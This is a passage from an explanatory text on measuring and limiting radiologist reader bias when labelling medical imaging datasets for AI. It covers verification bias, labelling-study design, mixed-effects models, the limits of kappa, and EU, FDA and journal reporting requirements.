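Verification bias arises when a reading affects who gets the test that would check it. Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 100 of them have cancer. Two readers, between them, flag 85 of the cancers and 400 healthy women, and all 485 have a biopsy. The biopsies correct the 400 false alarms. The 15 women whose cancers both readers missed have no biopsy, so the dataset labels them healthy.

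Suppose two readers find 85 of 100 cancers, and their readings become the labels. Measured against these labels, the readers found every cancer. The labels also favour a model that misses the same cancers as the readers. Suppose model A finds 80 cancers, all among the readers' 85, while model B finds 84, of which the readers found 72 and missed 12. Model B finds more cancers, but the 12 that the readers missed are counted as false alarms.

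Follow-up corrects some of the errors. If doctors diagnose nine of the 15 missed cancers before the next screening round, the developer can change those nine labels. Suppose model B had found seven of those nine cancers.

| | True sensitivity | By biopsy alone | By biopsy and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 85% | 100% | 90% |
| Model A | 80% | 94% | 85% |
| Model B | 84% | 85% | 84% |

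Follow-up removes almost all of the false gap between the models, but model A still looks slightly better. The last six cancers stay labelled healthy until a later screening finds them or they cause symptoms, and for some, neither may ever happen. These cancers are likely to be slow-growing, so the remaining errors affect one type of cancer more than others.

Follow-up can also overcorrect. If another 11 women develop cancer after the screening and doctors diagnose it before the next round, the records will show 20 cancers between rounds, not nine. Counting all 20 against the readers would lower their measured sensitivity to 81%, below the true figure. Reviewing the old mammograms can separate missed cancers from new ones, but a radiologist who knows the outcome sees faint signs more easily.

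The effect is large in real programmes. In the Norwegian screening data discussed earlier, adding two years of follow-up reduces the programme's measured sensitivity from 100% to 77%.

Verification can also be skewed towards negative films. BestBETs' *Chest XRay versus Chest CT for Diagnosis of Pneumonia* summarises a study of 428 patients admitted to an American hospital with pneumonia. CT made the diagnosis in 11% of them after a negative or unclear film, but not everyone with a positive film had a CT. Checking mainly negative films finds missed pneumonias but leaves false positives uncorrected, which is the reverse of what happens with biopsy.

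### When there is no outside answer

For some labels, no later test can settle which reader was right. A biopsy can show that a lump in the prostate is cancer, but it can't show where the edge of the prostate lies on each slice of an MRI. Surgeons sometimes remove the whole organ, but it changes shape once it is out of the body, and most patients in a dataset never have the operation.

Software can estimate the volume of dense tissue in a breast, but "dense" as a category is a convention, and no measurement can show where its boundary belongs. Later cancers can reveal that a reader put women in the wrong order of risk, but they can't reveal a constant shift in the reader's scores, because the shift leaves that order unchanged.

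For such labels, "bias" can only mean departure from a stated reference, such as the average of a named group of readers, a written protocol, or the needs of a particular use. If a reader's outlines give a prostate volume of 42 ml, that reader is biased by +2 ml against a panel whose average is 40 ml and by −2 ml against one whose average is 44 ml. Neither number measures how far the outline is from the truth. The claim that a whole profession draws the prostate too large has no meaning until someone specifies what it is too large for. A radiotherapy team may want a generous outline so that no tumour goes untreated, while a researcher tracking growth mainly needs every outline to follow the same rule.

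## Measuring and limiting reader effects in a new dataset

Comparing readers' labels in a new dataset can show how the readers differ, but it cannot reveal an error they all share. A team that plans for this comparison before anyone reads the first scan can measure most reader bias at little extra cost and remove some of it.

### A plan for the labelling

Suppose twelve radiologists are going to label a collection of chest films or mammograms. A workable plan has six steps:

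1. Write instructions that define every label, with example images of borderline cases and a category for scans that remain uncertain.
2. Give each reader a code, and store it with every label, along with the date and the scan's place in the session.
3. Assign scans to readers at random within each hospital.
4. Hide the other readers' labels, and any suggestions from software, until the reader has entered an answer.
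5. Put the same 100 or so scans into every reader's list, without marking them.
6. Show each reader some earlier scans again after several weeks, also unmarked.

The reader code matters most, because nobody can analyse the other steps without it, and it need not reveal the reader's name. Random assignment lets the team compare readers' averages, and the place in the session lets them check whether a reader's threshold drifts. They can use the common set to compare readers on identical scans, and the hidden repeats to measure occasion error. Blinding keeps the readings independent, though it doesn't estimate anything by itself.

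*A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) recommends an "uncertain" category because annotators without one may choose at random or according to their bias, and such errors are very hard to find later. Readers will also have different thresholds for "uncertain", so the team should compare how often each reader uses it.

### Instructions with and without pictures

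Longer instructions are not necessarily better. In an experiment published in 2023, 864 annotators outlined medical instruments in images after reading a short text, a long text, or the long text with pictures. Of these, 156 worked for four professional annotation companies and 708 through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. The researchers counted an outline as a severe error if it did not overlap the reference.

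The long text, which added detailed descriptions and counter-examples, made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced the odds of a severe error to 0.37 times the odds with the short text. The pictures helped mainly with difficult images and with finding the right object. They did not make annotators' outlines of correctly identified objects more accurate.

The task needed no medical training, so the effect may differ in size for radiologists, who already know what a nodule looks like. They are more likely to disagree about where "dense" begins or how large a heart must be, and pictures of borderline cases could help to align those thresholds. But if one senior radiologist picks the pictures, everyone may adopt that person's threshold. The readers would then agree more but share that radiologist's bias. Several people should choose the borderline examples, and the team should publish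 them with the dataset. The same researchers found no published instructions for 76% of the tasks they examined from recent competitions of a leading medical imaging society.

### Separating the reader from the scan

The earlier density example gave each reader's errors a variance of 100 for offset, 36 for reader-by-case error and 64 for occasion error. In a real project the team has to estimate these numbers. The usual tool is a mixed-effects model, which treats each score as a sum:

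score = overall average + scan + reader offset + reader-by-case error + occasion error

The "scan" term is how far above or below average this group of readers rates a scan, so it includes any error they share. The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as the overall average, with random ones, such as the reader offsets, which it treats as draws from a wider population of readers.

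If all twelve readers score the same 100 scans, any gap between two readers' averages comes from the readers. Each score contains reader-by-case and occasion error, with a combined variance of 100. Averaging over 100 scans cancels most of this error, so the measured gap between two readers will typically be off by 1.4 points.

The model shrinks a reader's estimated offset more when the reader has scored few scans. If a reader scores five shared scans and averages 12 points above the group, chance could easily explain part of that difference. When the variance between readers and the error variance of a single score are both 100, the error variance of the reader's average is 100/5 = 20. The model therefore multiplies the 12 points by 100/(100 + 20) and estimates an offset of 10.

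Separating reader-by-case error from occasion error requires repeat readings, because each reader sees each scan in the common set only once. A reader's two scores for the same scan differ only through occasion error, so half of their average squared difference estimates its variance. With 50 repeats for each of the twelve readers, that estimate would typically be within about 4 of the true value of 64. Subtracting it from the combined variance of 100 leaves about 36 for reader-by-case error. If readers remember the scans, however, their two scores will be too similar and the estimate of occasion error will be too low.

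To find out which kinds of scan a reader misjudges, the team can add a term for a recorded feature, such as whether the patient was lying down. The common set must then include enough scans of each kind.

For yes-or-no labels, a similar sum predicts the probability that a reader says yes. Scans on which everyone agrees provide little information about readers' thresholds. If 5% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 100 scans will include only about five from patients who have it, so the team should add diseased and borderline scans and record how it chose them. Asking readers for a confidence score from 0 to 100 also helps, because a developer can subtract an offset from a score but not from a "yes".

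Most published comparisons of readers are much smaller than this. Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, reviewed 79 of them and found a median of 47 patients and four readers. Nearly half used only two or three readers. A study with too few readers cannot estimate precisely how much radiologists in general vary, however many scans it includes. If four readers' offsets have a measured spread of 10 points, the 95% range for the spread among all radiologists runs from about 6 to 37 points. With twelve readers, it runs from about 7 to 17.

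### Why kappa is not enough

A kappa describes how much two readers disagree, but not in which direction. The two hypothetical pairs below each read 1,000 scans.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first reader says positive | 40 | 78 |
| Only the second reader says positive | 40 | 2 |
| Both say negative | 820 | 820 |
| Positive rates | 14.0% and 14.0% | 17.8% and 10.2% |
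| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In pair 2, nearly all the disagreements go in the same direction, so the readers have different offsets or thresholds. In pair 1, the disagreements are balanced. They could be random slips, or they could be bias if one reader over-calls disease in intensive care patients and the other in outpatients. Telling these apart requires repeat readings or a breakdown by patient type.

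Because kappa depends on how common positive labels are, it can also hide real differences in agreement. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed data from 401,682 English women whose two readers had each worked blinded. The readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at a first screening, when there are no earlier mammograms for comparison, and 2.8% at later screenings, but kappa was 0.62 in both cases.

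Quinn and colleagues recommend other measures for screening, including simple percentage agreement and an adjusted kappa known as PABAK. These do distinguish first screenings from later ones. But for yes-or-no labels PABAK is twice the agreement minus 1, so neither measure can distinguish pair 1 from pair 2. The full two-by-two table can distinguish them. In the English data, the first reader alone wanted to recall 3,076 women at first screenings, and the second reader alone wanted to recall 2,466. A dataset's publishers should therefore release the table for each pair of readers, or the individual labels.

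### Four ways to spend 12,000 readings

A team that can pay for 12,000 readings must choose between more scans and more readings of each scan. The table compares four designs using the density example, and assumes that women's true densities have a spread of 20 points. In the third design, the pairs change at random among the twelve readers. A "detectable gap" is the smallest difference between two readers' offsets that the design would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

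| Design | Different scans | Detectable gap, if assignment was random | Detectable gap, using only shared scans | Spread of the error a model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, 12,000 scans | 12,000 | None | None | 11.7 |
| Twelve readers, 1,000 random scans each | 12,000 | 2.8 points | None | 3.4 |
| Two readings of 6,000 scans | 6,000 | 1.6 points | 1.7 points | 3.4 |
| 10,800 single readings, plus 100 scans read by all twelve | 10,900 | 2.4 points | 4.0 points | 3.4 |

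If one radiologist labels every image, the labels follow that reader's scale, and the team has no way to detect a bias in it. Giving the reader some of the same images again, without saying so, would measure only how consistent the reader is.

If twelve readers each score 1,000 randomly assigned scans, the team can measure differences between readers even though no two of them see the same scan. The readers' sets of patients are alike on average, so a difference between their average scores must come mostly from the readers. The team can also compare readers within recorded groups, such as patients from one hospital. But it cannot tell how much of the variation in a reader's scores comes from real differences between scans and how much is error. It also has to trust that the assignment was random.

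Reading 6,000 scans twice gives the most precise comparison of readers and a good measure of how far they disagree on individual scans. But it covers half as many scans as single reading would, and it does not reduce the bias that a model learns, because the same twelve people supply the labels. This design suits a test set, or a disease so rare that there are no more scans to label.

The last design covers 1,100 fewer scans (9%), but its comparison of readers does not depend on random assignment. In the Hanoi chest X-ray collection, a set of scans read by everyone would have shown whether the seven readers who marked almost nothing had high thresholds or healthier patients. This design is probably the best of the four for a large training set, though none includes hidden repeats. Adding 50 repeats for each reader would leave 10,300 different scans.

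Once the team knows the offsets, it can subtract them. In this example, shifting every reader's scores to the average of the twelve reduces the typical error of a single label from 14.1 points to about 10.4, before counting the shared error, which is nearly as good as the 10.0 points from reading every scan twice. The correction reduces noise, which matters for small datasets and for test labels. It does not change the average that a model learns from randomly assigned scans, because the offsets already cancel there as far as they can.

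### Relabel old scans or label new ones?

The result from Khetan and colleagues described earlier generally supports labelling new images rather than relabelling old ones. The case for relabelling is stronger when a single reader labelled the existing dataset, because new readings of the old scans can measure that reader's bias.

Suppose one reader has scored 10,000 mammograms and the developer can afford 1,000 more readings, shared among ten other readers. If they score new mammograms, the first reader's bias is only slightly diluted, and the typical error a model learns falls from 11.7 points to 10.6. If they score a random 1,000 of the old mammograms without seeing the first scores, the developer can estimate the first reader's offset relative to the ten and subtract it from all 10,000 scores. The typical error then falls to about 6.8 points. The remaining error is mostly the first reader's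 reader-by-case error, along with the average offset of the ten new readers. In both cases, any error shared by all the readers adds to these figures.

A developer might prefer to send readers only the images whose labels look wrong. In *Automated detection of poor-quality data*, Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) describe a method for finding such images, which they used in developing a commercial product for fertility clinics. The method trains several models and flags images whose labels they repeatedly fail to predict. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, and the method found 88% of those errors. Removing the flagged images raised a new model's accuracy from 63.1% to 94.7%.

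Dakka and colleagues then applied the method to 5,856 chest films of children. It flagged about 200 as uninformative and none as mislabelled. A radiologist who did not know the labels read 100 of the suspect films and 100 others. Agreement with the original labels (kappa) was about 0.05 for the suspect films and 0.65 for the others. The method evidently finds films that are hard to read, and it may be worth having a second reader look at them. But if they are deleted from a test set, the model's score will no longer reflect how it does on such films, which hospitals will still encounter.

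The method cannot find the habits of a dataset's only reader. It compares each label with the majority of labels on similar images, and Dakka and colleagues report that it fails when about half of the labels in both classes are wrong. It can also fail within one kind of film, even if most of the dataset is correct. Suppose 1,000 films show the same kind of harmless haze. One reader labels 900 of them, all as infections, and a more accurate colleague labels the other 100 correctly. The models will learn to label the haze as infection, and the method will flag the 100 correct labels as mistakes. It is better at finding slips and scans that deserve another look than at measuring reader bias.

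### When nobody recorded the readers

Many existing datasets have no reader codes. The simplest remedy is to ask the hospital for them, since it can replace each radiologist's name with a random code before releasing the records.

If the codes identifying the original readers no longer exist, the developer can have several new readers label a random sample blind. Suppose they label 400 films, of which 36 are positive only in the dataset and 12 are positive only by the new panel's majority. The dataset's positive rate is 6 percentage points higher than the panel's, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If nearly all the extra positives come from one hospital or from portable machines, those films may have had their own reader or labelling rule. This comparison cannot show which of the original readers were responsible for the difference.

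Dates can provide a further clue to reader effects if one radiologist usually reads a whole day's films. With 50 films a day and 20% of them positive, chance alone would give the daily share of positives a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. If the observed figure is 9 points, something that changes from day to day must account for the rest. That could be the radiologist on duty or the patients, so a rota showing who read each day would be much stronger evidence than the dates alone.

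None of this lets the developer correct each reader's labels or give better readers more weight. A new test set, with several blinded readers and outside evidence where it exists, may therefore be a better use of money than repairing the old labels. It can at least show how much the unknown readers' habits affect the finished model.

### What regulators and journals ask

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, including how developers must manage annotation and labelling. Training and test data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", as quoted in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). Developers must also look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety. A radiologist's high threshold could well be such a bias, but the article does not specify how many people must label a scan.

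The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules for these products to 2 August 2028. It also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

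According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards that the EU requested for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. A proposal described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* would go much further than the delay. It would keep medical devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, unless the Commission later reinstated some of them.

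The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology recommends that manufacturers describe how they set the reference standard, including the number and qualifications of any clinicians whose readings they used to set it.

Journals rely on reporting checklists. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 guidance documents specific to imaging, including the 2024 update of CLAIM, a 44-item checklist for imaging AI studies. Under CLAIM, authors should report annotators' qualifications and training and the variability between annotators, which they can measure only if at least some scans have more than one reading. RIDGE, the checklist for image-segmentation software, calls for several experts. The Canadian Association of Radiologists recommends either a consensus of several experts or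 a check against patients' outcomes.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI in all fields of medicine. Its protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that without such guidance, people reading these studies have difficulty judging their quality. Under the general STARD checklist, which STARD-AI extends, authors should describe the reference standard and state whether the people who applied it knew the result of the test under study.

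| Text | What it asks about readers or labels | Does it ask for more than one reader? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Managed labelling, few errors, a search for harmful biases | No |
| FDA guidance, 2022 | Number and qualifications of clinicians, and how they set the standard | Not as a requirement, since guidance is not binding |
| CLAIM, 2024 | Qualifications, training and variability | Only indirectly, to measure variability |
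| STARD-AI | The reference standard and how people applied it | No |
| RIDGE | How experts drew the outlines | Yes, especially for testing |
| Canadian Association of Radiologists | How experts or outcomes confirmed the labels | Yes, unless outcomes confirm the labels |

A more specialised checklist, CLEARR-AI, covers annotation. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* presents it as a way to judge how a team collected and reported labels for any images that people interpret, and tests it on microscope slides.
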